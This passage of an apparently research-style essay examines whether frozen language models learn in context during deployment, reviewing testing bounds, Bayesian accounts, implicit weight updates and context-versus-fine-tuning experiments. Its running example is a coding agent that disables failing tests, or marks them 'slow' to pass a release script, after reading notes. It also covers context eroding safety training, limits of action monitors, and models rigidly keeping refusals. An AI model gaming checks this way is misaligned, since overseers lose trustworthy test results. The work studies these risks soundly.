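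Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If real use has the same mix, the bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of real use instead of 0.2%, $r$ is 51 and the bound rises to about 5% (4% by an exact calculation). Just 300 more tests of that class bring the bound down to about 0.2%. But testers have to know which class to add, and few would have thought to list "repositories where engineers leave notes about disabled tests".

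*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody thought to list. Its method keeps a running upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure, and testers can stop when the bound is low enough. With real coding-agent data, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%, even though the tests and the target had the same mix of sessions. The guarantee extends to a different mix only if the ratio between the two is known and bounded.

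For ordinary safety tests, $r$ appears to be large. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. About 94.6% of real conversations were therefore not labelled as tests, compared with at most 1.1% of the traditional test transcripts, so $r$ is at least 86. With $r$ that high, 10,000 clean tests of this kind could not support a bound lower than about 2.6%.

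A high $r$ weakens the guarantee but doesn't make the model worse. Developers choose many tests because they are hard, so the failure rate may well be lower in ordinary use than in testing. Relying on this requires judging which contexts are hard, and in-context learning complicates that judgement because dozens of harmless-looking documents can together make a context dangerous.

Williams and colleagues also tried to reduce the mismatch. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures to forecast how often they would occur after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. This is the best evidence for the fixed-function argument, because it shows that tests of a frozen model can predict its behaviour when the contexts are realistic. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, of how often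 it would use the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attributed most of that error to differences between the simulated and real environments. The main forecasts covered single replies in ChatGPT and left out coding agents, so they are little evidence of how a model would behave during a job that lasts four days.

The same data are evidence against the idea that a test result stays valid until the next update. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was deployed than between that model and its successor. Williams and colleagues caution that changes to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, may explain some of this variation. But a system prompt is part of the context, so behaviour would still be changing for reasons other than the weights.

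### Contexts that no test reaches

Suppose that testing stops at 50,000 tokens and some users build up histories of 500,000, which current Claude models can hold. These contexts have a probability of zero in testing, so no finite $r$ exists and the formula gives no bound. The model could pass every test and still fail in every long session. Bishop and Povyakalo's method allows for this by assuming that an untested class may fail every time. If 5% of real sessions are longer than anything tested, the best available bound on the overall failure rate is about 5%, and more short tests won't lower it.

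Testing a few long sessions helps less than one might hope. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that developers tested on very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it always snows. Let risky contexts make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the tests and $\delta$ of real use, and let $L$ be the difference in average harm between risky and other contexts. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimating the real risk from $m$ random tests, there is a model on which

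$$\text{expected error} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose a model always fails in risky contexts and never elsewhere ($L = 1$), and risky contexts make up one in 100,000 contexts in testing and one in ten in use. With 10,000 tests, there is a 90% chance that none includes a risky context, and the estimate will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average.

The proof concerns a worst case, in which a model's behaviour in safe contexts reveals nothing about its behaviour in risky ones. Real models are probably not so discontinuous. An agent that repairs failing tests after 50,000 tokens will very likely do so after 60,000. It is much less clear that it will still do so after 500,000, when it has read dozens of notes that recommend the opposite. Kaur separately requires any safety evaluation to show that good behaviour in the tests reflects a general property of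 the model and extends beyond the inputs tried.

The fixed-function argument therefore answers the fear that a model gradually becomes something other than what its developer released. Nothing accumulates in the weights, and after a reset the next user gets the model that the developer tested. But the argument doesn't show that the tests covered what the coding agent does on Thursday. The Oxford post acknowledges, in a passage on inspecting models' internal workings, that nobody can test every prompt. To extend the test results to untested contexts, a defender of the argument needs some reason to expect the model to respond to them in much the same way, and the most obvious place to look for one is how pretraining taught the model to respond to contexts at all.

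## The case that pretraining already settled how models learn in context

Pretraining gives a language model an enormous amount of practice at adjusting to contexts. To predict the next word of a document, it helps to work out whether the document is a recipe, a court judgment or a Python file. Some researchers think in-context learning is little more than this kind of recognition. On their view, a model that reads a company's codebase recognises which of many familiar situations it is in, and its weights already determine what it will do in each. A developer who knew enough about those situations could then use test results to predict the model's behaviour in untested contexts.

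### In-context learning as recognition

The usual way to make this precise is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, give a formal version and credit the idea to earlier work by Xie and colleagues. Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis about the task or kind of text at hand, $c$ for the context and $y$ for what comes next. Then

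$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_h p(y \mid h, c)\,p(h \mid c), \qquad p(h \mid c) = \frac{p(c \mid h)\,p(h)}{\sum_{h'} p(c \mid h')\,p(h')}$$

Before it reads anything, the model gives each hypothesis a prior, $p(h)$. As it reads, it gives more weight to hypotheses that made the text likely and less to the others. Its prediction is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent considers two hypotheses about a repository: its engineers repair failing tests (90%) or they disable them (10%). A note about a disabled test is four times as likely if they disable them. One note moves the odds of the second hypothesis from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%, and a second note moves them to 16:9, or 64%. If the agent would disable the next failing test 80% of the time under the second hypothesis and 5% of the time under the first, its overall chance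 of doing so rises from 12.5% to 53%. The agent got the two notes from its context and everything else in this calculation, including the hypotheses and their starting probabilities, from training.

A Bayesian reasoner responds in similar ways to contexts that carry similar evidence, so a developer could estimate its priors from some contexts and predict its behaviour in others. The argument from fixed weights doesn't establish this predictability on its own, because a lookup table is also a fixed function, and testing some of its entries gives no information about the rest.

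Real models may only approximate Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner reaches the same conclusion from independent pieces of evidence in any order, but in the programming experiments with false tests, GPT-5 tended to pass whichever test it saw last. Some researchers prefer to describe in-context learning as gradient descent inside the model. The two descriptions can both be true, because gradient descent could be the procedure that produces the Bayesian result.

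### What the training data decide

If pretraining settles how a model learns in context, changing the training data should change that learning in predictable ways. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) tests this on small transformers in three artificial settings. In the simplest, each sequence lists balls drawn from one of $D$ urns, and the model has to predict the next ball. A memorising model infers which of its training urns the balls are coming from, while a generalising model predicts from a running count of the balls. Both strategies are Bayesian, but the memorising model's prior includes only the urns used in training, while the generalising model's prior includes every possible urn.

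Models trained on few urns memorised, and models trained on many generalised. With a middling number, models generalised at first and switched to memorising as training went on. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Memorising predicts the training data better, but it is a more complicated strategy, and neural networks tend to prefer simple ones. After $N$ steps of training, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

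$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the advantage of memorising in prediction error, and the last term is the penalty for its extra complexity. The three constants α, β and γ have to be fitted to the models' behaviour, but they were enough to predict outputs across 11 training runs. Across 72 variations of the set-up, the formula explained 97% of the variance on average in a curve-fitting task, and its predictions matched the models' 92% of the time in a classification task.

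This is strong evidence that training determines how small models learn in context, but it is less useful to developers of large models. Wurgaft and colleagues knew exactly which urns their models had seen and could write down both strategies in advance, whereas nobody has a list of the tasks in a large part of the web. Wider networks also memorised more, so a small model may be a poor guide to a large one. The fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, and extending them to unfamiliar tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues call an important next step, would be more useful for safety.

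### Tasks outside the training data

Exact Bayesian reasoning makes a stark prediction about unfamiliar tasks. If $p(h)$ is zero, then $p(h \mid c)$ is zero for every context, so no amount of evidence can lead the model to a hypothesis that training left out. Real transformers can do better than this, as Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*

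In Goddard and colleagues' main experiment, each task was a direction in ten-dimensional space, which fixed a linear rule connecting inputs to outputs. A context contained up to 50 examples of one rule. They trained twelve models, each on directions within a set angle of a central one. The angles ranged from 15° to 180°, and 180° covers every direction. Models trained on angles below about 120° did well on new directions inside their range and badly on those outside it. Models trained on wider angles did about equally well on all directions, even those almost opposite the centre. These models beat the best Bayesian predictor for their training tasks, because that predictor can only use the nearest direction in the training range.

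The result is less impressive than the angles suggest. In ten dimensions, a range of 120° covers about 94% of all directions, so these models had seen tasks from most of the space. But the threshold was about the same in three dimensions, where 120° covers only 75%, and it was similar for models with two layers and ten. The threshold rose to about 135° when the examples contained noise. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments by others in which transformers failed on different kinds of unfamiliar task, such as directions at right angles to all those in training.

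A model may therefore be able to learn tasks in context that go beyond those in its training data. The weights still determine what it learns from a given context, but a developer could not have predicted this from the list of training tasks. Filtering the data thus gives less assurance. If these findings carry over to language, some context might still teach a model a behaviour even after every example of it had been removed from the training text.

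For a model trained on a vast collection of text, most unwanted behaviours will be rare in the data, not absent from it. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, prove a bound on how far an ideal Bayesian model will still be from identifying the true task θ* after $T$ examples:

$$\text{expected error} \;\le\; \frac{C}{T}\,\log\frac{1}{\pi(\theta^*)} + O\!\left(\frac{\log T}{T}\right)$$

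In this formula, $\pi(\theta^*)$ is the prior for the true task and $C$ is a constant. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the task's rarity, so a task a thousand times rarer needs far fewer than a thousand times as many examples. If the prior is zero, the error never vanishes.

Azizian and Hasan varied the share of unusual tasks in training. A larger share made models better at tasks far from the typical ones, but this advantage disappeared when the total number of training tasks was small. They also tried sequences in which earlier values strongly influence later ones, as words do in language. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on these sequences but barely changed it on sequences with weaker links. So even if pretraining settles how a model learns in context, the model may learn badly where training data were scarce.

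### Whether a frozen model can build new concepts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in a March 2026 post that a model with frozen weights can use and recombine the concepts it learned in training but cannot build a large body of new ones from its context. If so, there is a limit to what a model could learn without oversight during deployment.

Byrnes illustrates the point with a thought experiment about linear algebra. Suppose someone trains a language model only on text from before the subject existed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the textbooks do not cover, or take the subject further. Understanding a sentence about eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, which depend on further concepts. The model produces each token in one pass through its layers, and information only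 moves forward within a pass. It therefore has a few dozen layers in which to work through the whole chain of concepts, and it starts the next pass with the same weights.

Byrnes argues that having the model write notes would not help, because the notes are more text that it has to understand from scratch. By contrast, a student who spends weeks on the same textbooks changes their own brain and soon no longer has to start from the beginning. Byrnes grants that a context can imitate a few steps of real learning, but not the millions it takes to become an expert. Byrnes also warns against concluding that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

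Nobody has run the experiment, so Byrnes relies on indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which suggests they cannot simply put the knowledge in the context. Byrnes also says models are most likely to fail on unusual private codebases, whose many interconnected parts appear nowhere on the internet. If this is right, the coding agent is more likely to misunderstand how the company's software works than to absorb it too thoroughly.

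A commenter called Alex replied that there is little difference in principle between updating the weights and adding to the KV cache, since both are stored numbers that affect how the model processes the next token. A model could work out what a matrix is and write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, which would leave a rich representation of the idea in the cache that the model can use when processing later tokens. Each token it writes also carries a result from the last layer back to the first, so a long chain of reasoning can involve far more successive steps than a single forward pass. Alex conceded that current models are bad at this and that pretraining may not teach it, but thought that reinforcement learning might.

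Byrnes answered that the model's own explanation is only another textbook, and that no text could get such a model to understand eigenvectors in a single pass. Another commenter pointed out a difference between the cache and the weights. The early layers of later tokens can use only the cache entries from early layers, which have had little processing. Deeper results can reach them only through the model's choice of a word. Changing the weights avoids this bottleneck because it can alter every layer directly. Alex agreed but thought models might manage despite the bottleneck.

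Byrnes is right that a single pass has limited depth. But the conclusion also requires that no series of passes could divide up the work, and only experiments can establish that.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, ran roughly a small version of the test. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a grid and showed models only the sequence of words along a long random walk across it. They then gave examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked the models to apply it to a new word. In smaller open models, the internal representations of the words came to mirror the grid, but the models mostly failed to use that structure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates outright,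 the Gemini models they tried applied the rule almost perfectly.

The failure on grids is what Byrnes would expect, because the models could not turn raw context into a structure they could use. The success with coordinates fits Alex's reply better. The coordinates were also just text in the context, so a model that could write such a description for itself might overcome the difficulty. A textbook is more like the list of coordinates than the random walk, because it explains its concepts. The most capable models in this experiment date from 2025, so the experiment doesn't show what current models can do.

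AI's progress in mathematics does not settle the matter either. Byrnes acknowledged in the comments that language models had achieved impressive results in the field, but said mathematicians seemed to agree that the models had not come up with useful new concepts. Byrnes's prediction about linear algebra concerns a model that has to learn its basic concepts from the context. A model that solves hard problems in an established field has already learned many of the relevant concepts from existing work in its training data, so its success does not refute the prediction. Testing the prediction would still require withholding a whole field from the training data.

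Even if Byrnes is right, the benefit for safety is modest, because an agent can disable a test, flatter its user or hide a mistake without learning new concepts.

### When the options include bad ones

Text from the web contains plenty of careless engineers, flatterers and liars, and a model that predicts such text well must have some idea of how they carry on. Recognition then becomes a risk, because a context can lead the model to the wrong hypothesis. Suppose that a model gives some unwanted behaviour prior odds of one to a million, and that each example of it in the context multiplies the odds by $r$. After $n$ examples,

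$$\text{odds} = 10^{-6} \times r^{\,n}, \qquad \text{which are even when } n = \frac{\ln 10^6}{\ln r}$$

If each example doubles the odds of the unwanted behaviour, it takes 20 examples to make them about even. If each raises the odds by only a tenth, it takes about 145. The table gives the probability of the behaviour after different numbers of examples.

| Examples in the context | Each doubles the odds | Each multiplies the odds by 1.1 |
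|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0007% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.002% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 1.4% |
| 145 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

Steadily accumulating evidence thus produces an abrupt change in behaviour. In the middle column, a developer who ran 1,000 tests with ten examples each would have a 36% chance of seeing no failures, although almost every session with thirty examples would fail. Making the behaviour much less likely at the start also helps less than one might hope. If further training cut the prior odds from one in a million to one in a billion, a context would need only ten more examples to reach the same odds when each example doubles them, or about 72 more when each multiplies them by 1.1.

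The calculation is also pessimistic because it assumes that every example supports the same conclusion and adds new evidence, which is seldom true of a real repository. If each note about a disabled test doubles the odds but each properly repaired test cuts them by 10%, nine repairs for every note are enough to make the odds fall overall. Twenty copies of one engineer's note should also count for little more than one copy. The odds depend on the balance of evidence in the whole context, so the dozens of notes in the company's repository might have almost no effect on an agent that also reads thousands of careful commits.

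Arora and colleagues used the same reasoning to study what post-training changes. They derived a formula for the probability that a model gives to the next example of a behaviour after $n$ examples:

$$\frac{P_+^{\,Kn+1}\rho_+ + P_-^{\,Kn+1}\rho_-}{P_+^{\,Kn}\rho_+ + P_-^{\,Kn}\rho_-}$$

The behaviour and its alternatives have priors $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$, and they give probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ to an example of the behaviour. $K$ measures how much the model learns from each example. The factor $r$ in the calculation above corresponds to $(P_+/P_-)^K$. Post-training could therefore protect against a behaviour by lowering its prior, so the odds start lower, or by lowering $r$, so they rise more slowly.

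Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the prior for unwanted behaviours but did not make them harder to learn in context, and enough examples could bring them back. If this holds more widely, safety training makes these behaviours unlikely at the start of a session but leaves the model able to produce them.

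The strength of this finding depends on whether the formula describes the model correctly. Across seven models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the formula's average error was 0.163, while three formulas that don't assume Bayes' rule had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Arora and colleagues therefore do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The formula did better on small models trained from scratch. When fitted to the first 5% of each learning curve, it predicted the rest more accurately than any of the other formulas.

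Experiments on the same small models provide some evidence that post-training can do more than lower a prior. Arora and colleagues trained the models on five artificial sources of text, then further on only one of them. A little of this extra training mostly shifted the prior, and more of it also damaged what the models had learned about the other four. But larger models needed more of it before the prior shifted.

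### Safety rules that resist the context

Trained behaviour is sometimes hard to change through context, even when it should change. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) gave twelve models 351 dilemmas in which an AI has to choose, for example, between its own survival and people's safety. They then added a short update that changed which action was safe. In one illustration, a process is writing many files to a company's server. It looks like a scheduled backup, so the cautious choice is to log it and wait. The update reveals that the process is encrypting the company's files, which makes waiting harmful.

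When a model had first chosen the safe action, it kept that choice after the update in 32.4% of cases on average, with a range of 16.2% to 77.6% across models. On everyday questions unrelated to safety, the average was 15.1%. Models therefore followed the context more often than not, but they kept to trained safety rules about twice as often as they kept to ordinary answers.

The models had usually understood the update. Choi and Kwon used another model to classify 121 written explanations of failures. The explanations came from eleven models, ten of which acknowledged the update every time. In 76% of the explanations, the model wrote that it would refuse that kind of action whatever the circumstances. This counts against any version of the argument about training without oversight in which contexts easily override what developers trained into the weights.

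In Bayesian terms, a strong prior can outweigh one contrary sentence and still be outweighed by a hundred examples, so this result and the one on Llama are compatible. But this flexibility is also a weakness of the Bayesian account, because almost any outcome will fit some choice of priors and evidence strength if nobody knows either. The account yields predictions only when someone measures these quantities on some contexts and checks them on others, as Arora and colleagues did with the first 5% of each curve.

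Claude Sonnet 4.6 stuck to its original action in 43.8% of cases despite the new evidence, and in two thirds of its 21 written explanations it treated the update as probably fabricated or manipulative. An alarming update does little to distinguish manipulation from a real emergency, because people would send one in either case. Choi and Kwon consider Claude's suspicion excessive, partly because it showed none on the everyday questions, though they accept that some distrust of unverified text may be reasonable.

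Checking an agent's actions from outside requires the same knowledge of the situation. In 24 further scenarios, filters given only the proposed action let through every harmful decision to wait, while a model also given the state of the system caught all 24. Choi and Kwon treat the second result as an upper limit, since a real monitor may not have such complete information.

Choi and Kwon warn that making models respond more readily to updates could also make them easier to manipulate, though they did not measure this. In the programming experiments with false tests, training a model to resist those tests also made it follow correct feedback less often. A developer who measures only whether a model is misled, or only whether it ignores correct feedback, could easily make the other problem worse.

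## Whether a context does what a weight update does

The arguments from fixed weights and from pretraining both depend on a distinction between giving a model something to read and changing the model itself. *Learning without training* proves that, for any single output, some change to the weights would have had exactly the same effect as the context, and gives a formula for that change. This weakens the distinction, but it supports the view that in-context learning is a form of training only a little. Experiments that teach models the same material through context and through weight updates have found large differences.

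### An exact equivalence, one query at a time

The step that follows attention in each layer of a transformer, called the feed-forward step, begins by multiplying each token's vector by a matrix of weights, $W$. In the simplest kind of layer, all a context can do is change the vector that $W$ multiplies. Let $a$ be attention's output for the newest token without the context, and let $a+\delta$ be its output with the context. Then

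$$W(a+\delta) = (W+\Delta W)\,a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^{\top}}{|a|^2}$$

The left side is what the model computes, and the right side is what a model with different weights would compute without seeing the context. Because $a^{\top}a = |a|^2$, multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W\delta$, so the two sides are equal. The formula works whenever $a$ is not zero. Many other changes to $W$ would also satisfy the equation, but this implicit weight update is the smallest. It has no effect on vectors at right angles to $a$.

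A small example shows how it works. Suppose that

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad a+\delta=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

The context has added $\delta = (0, 1)$, and $W\delta = (0, 2)$. The formula gives

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

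The original weights turn (1, 1) into (1, 2) as well, so both routes agree.

For a second query, attention's output is (1, 1) whether or not the context is present, and the right result is (1, 2). The update from the first query gives (1, 4) instead, because (1, 1) points partly in the direction that the update acts on. An update that exactly reproduces the context's effect on one query can therefore introduce an error on another.

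A different update, with rows (0, 0) and (2, −2), gives the right result for both queries but not for a third. If attention's output is (0, 1) and the context makes no difference to it, the result should be (0, 2), but this update gives (0, 0). One fixed update can match a context on every query only if the context's effect, $W\delta$, is a linear function of $a$, and in general it is not. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that is used for every query.

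The coding agent's notes about disabled tests correspond to one change of weights when it decides what to do about a failing test, and to a different change when it names a variable a moment later. Because there is no single altered model to examine, a tester needs the notes themselves.

*Learning without training* does, however, describe an approximation, which involves computing the exact updates for a set of sample queries and fitting one fixed matrix, a "thought patch", to all of them. In a one-layer transformer trained on a curve-fitting problem, the patch's error on new queries shrank as the number of samples rose from 1 to 100. A good enough patch would turn a context into a weight edit that survives a reset. But someone would have to compute and install the patch, which doesn't happen when a model only reads the context.

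### From a toy layer to real models

Early versions of the theorem covered only a simplified layer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended it to any position in the text, any layer, and the normalisation steps that standard transformers use. In these layers, part of attention's output bypasses the feed-forward step, so the equivalence needs a second correction, applied to the layer's final output. The extended result still covers generating only one token.

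Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended the proof to the designs behind Gemma, Llama, Falcon and other widely used open models. To test it, they asked a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars, from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. Then they removed the prompt and the text so far, and changed the weights to compensate, using a new set of changes for every token.

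With 32-bit arithmetic, the patched model chose the same token as the original every time. With a less precise 16-bit format, agreement fell to 87.5%, because the formula divides by numbers close to zero. A more numerically stable version brought agreement back to 100%. The method also worked when the context included an image.

So the equivalence holds in real models, but a tester cannot use it to predict what an unfamiliar context will do. To compute each patch, Goldwaser and colleagues first had to run the original model with the context and record every layer's output. The patch stores the result of reading the context. Infinitely many other patches would have the same effect. In theory, changing the last layer alone could reproduce the entire effect, so the patches do not show where in the model any learning took place.

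*Learning without training* acknowledges that the equivalence implies little. The model never computes the update, and the identity holds even for untrained weights. A freshly initialised model that produces gibberish also "updates its weights" in response to text in this sense, so the identity alone cannot be evidence of learning.

Under the theorem, every context has a matching change of weights for a given query, but it does not follow that every change of weights has a matching context. The theorem therefore does not show that Chan's warning about fine-tuning, that harmless data may weaken a model's safety training, also applies to contexts. That would need to be tested.

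### Gradient descent inside the model

A stronger claim is that the model runs gradient descent, the procedure used in ordinary training, as it processes its context. This is exactly true in one simplified case, linear attention, which omits the exponential and the normalisation and weights each earlier value by the raw score $q \cdot k_i$. With suitable weights, a linear attention layer performs one step of gradient descent.

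Suppose that a context contains two examples of a rule, in which 1 goes with 2 and 2 goes with 4, and then asks about 3. A learner that fits a line $y = \omega x$ might start from a slope of zero and measure its squared error:

$$L(\omega)=\tfrac12\sum_i(\omega x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad L'(0)=-(1\cdot 2+2\cdot 4)=-10$$

A step of size 0.1 moves the slope from 0 to 1, so the learner answers 3. The correct answer is 6, and further steps would get closer to it. Linear attention arrives at the same 3 without storing a slope anywhere. It adds up the answers in the context, and weights each one by 0.1 times its own input times the new input:

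$$(0.1\cdot1\cdot3)\cdot2+(0.1\cdot2\cdot3)\cdot4=0.6+2.4=3$$

This correspondence comes from *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which gave weights that produce it and found that simplified transformers trained on such problems learn something similar. In the same month, *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) made the stronger claim that GPT models in effect fine-tune themselves on their context. The paper supported this claim with experiments on large models and language tasks, but its formal analysis also assumed linear attention.

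Transformers can carry out many algorithms if someone sets the weights by hand. The harder question was whether training would produce such weights. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) studied this for curve-fitting problems in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. As *Context Collapse* recounts, they showed that the best possible single-layer model performs one step of gradient descent, rescaled in each direction to suit the data. In a stack of layers, each layer can perform one step.

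Two papers that appeared at conferences in 2024 questioned whether any of this applies to real language models: *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) and *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023). Shen et al. separate two easily confused claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent. The second is that ordinary pretraining produces weights that do this for any task. The constructions establish only the first claim.

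Shen and colleagues also found that the constructed weights differ greatly from real ones. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would have to be zero, whereas the real matrices have far fewer entries even near zero. One constructed matrix also contains the step size divided by the number of examples, so fixed weights could suit only one context length, and with no examples the entry would be infinite. GPT-J, another open model, kept about the same in-context ability on a news-sorting task during a stretch of training in which its weights continued to change, which is hard to explain if the ability depends on one exact arrangement of weights.

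Shen and colleagues' other main objection is that in-context learning depends on the order of the examples. LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when they put the same eight examples into ten different orders, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. This rules out an exact match with that procedure, but it is less decisive against training as developers practise it, because they usually work through the data in small batches, which makes the order matter there too.

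*Learning without training* offers newer evidence on the other side, comparing the implicit updates with real fine-tuning on the same examples in a transformer trained to fit lines. Both reduced the error at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions. Each further example also changed the implicit weights less than the one before, until the changes almost vanished. But the correspondence was always most likely to hold for line fitting. Every example there comes from the same rule, so later examples naturally add little, whereas a coding agent may encounter quite different material on its fourth day than on its first.

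The paper also proves that the implicit updates for any text, token by token, amount to steps of gradient descent on some loss, but it points out that this is true of any sequence of changes. If a weight moves from 3 to 5 for no reason, someone can define the loss as $-2w$, which has a slope of −2, and one step of size 1 then produces the same move. Because the loss was chosen to fit the move, it doesn't explain it. The informative part is the size of each step, which measures how much one more token changed the result.

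This matters for the strong version of the claim about unoverseen training, which requires an objective separate from the one that training rewarded. Fitting the examples in the context is not a separate objective, and in the general case "objective" is only a label that an observer applies afterwards. On the Bayesian account, even the word "learning" may overstate what happens. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) concludes from a mathematical model of pretraining that the process is more about identifying a task than learning it.

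### Teaching the same material both ways

Experiments can compare the effects of context and fine-tuning without identifying the mechanism. If the effects were the same, a model given some material in its context and a model fine-tuned on that material should answer new questions in the same way.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. One dataset consisted of 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in a sentence introducing Daphne Barrington as the director of a certain film. The test gave the model the description and had it choose among four names.

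Without any of this material, the model scored near chance. After fine-tuning, it scored close to zero, worse than chance, because it always picked names that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training. With all the sentences in its context, it got nearly every question right.

A second dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles, with invented words in place of the real ones so that the model could not rely on what it already knew. Here fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because the model could also work out the answer from related facts. Putting articles in the context still worked better for reversals and simple logical deductions, even though Lampinen and colleagues included only about an eighth of them to limit the context's length. It helped very little with categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

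The results suggest that a model can do more with a statement it has just read than with one it was trained on. Suppose the company's internal wiki mentions that the release script skips any test marked "slow". An agent with that page in its context may well work out that marking a failing test "slow" will get it past the script. A model fine-tuned on the same sentence would be less likely to work this out. In this respect, letting a model read text without oversight could have wider effects than fine-tuning it on the same text without oversight.

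Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the documents and write out what followed from them, then fine-tuned on both the documents and those conclusions. Fine-tuning then often matched or beat in-context learning, so the gap is not a fixed limit on what weights can hold. They tested only one model, and some of their invented words seem to have made the in-context task harder than it would be with ordinary names.

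Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning in a different kind of test. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught 18 open models artificial languages, each defined by a hidden grammar for strings of symbols. The models saw between 1 and 1,024 valid strings and no instructions. Ghosh and colleagues then tested whether a model gave higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

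Every model scored above 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in context, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, though in a few, such as Mistral-7B, the scores were close.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lampinen's questions depend on statements that the model can look up and combine, and attention gives it direct access to them. In the other study, the model has to infer the rules of a hidden grammar from many meaningless strings, because no single string states them. If the same difference holds for the coding agent, it will pick up an explicit note about disabling tests more readily than an unwritten habit that shows only across hundreds of commits.

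Ghosh and colleagues also changed up to five rules of the grammar to test how well the learning generalized. Both methods coped with the language closest to the original but did poorly on the rest, so fine-tuning's advantage disappeared as soon as the test differed from the training material. The same strings tended to be easy or hard for both methods, but the correlation stayed below 0.8 and usually fell as the number of examples rose. In-context learning and fine-tuning thus look most alike after a few examples and least alike in very long contexts, which are the main safety worry.

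In-context learning also depended much more than fine-tuning on which symbols the language used. When Ghosh and colleagues kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens that rarely appear in pretraining, in-context learning did worst of all, while fine-tuning barely suffered. This fits the view that pretraining largely determines how a model learns from context. The study covers only models of up to 13 billion weights, without instruction tuning, and in-context ability varied a great deal even between these. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, although in-context learning and fine-tuning may well still differ in kind.

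### Order and forgetting

The two ways of learning also respond differently to the order of the material. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, trained small transformers on a puzzle from a study of human learning. Each coloured animal belonged at a point on a five-by-five grid, and its colour determined one coordinate and the type of animal the other. They gave the networks the positions of 9 of the 25 combinations and tested them on the other 16.

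Networks that could learn only by changing their weights memorised the nine examples and failed on the remaining animals. Other networks, which had first practised on many puzzles of this type, placed almost all of the remaining animals correctly with their weights frozen and the nine examples in context.

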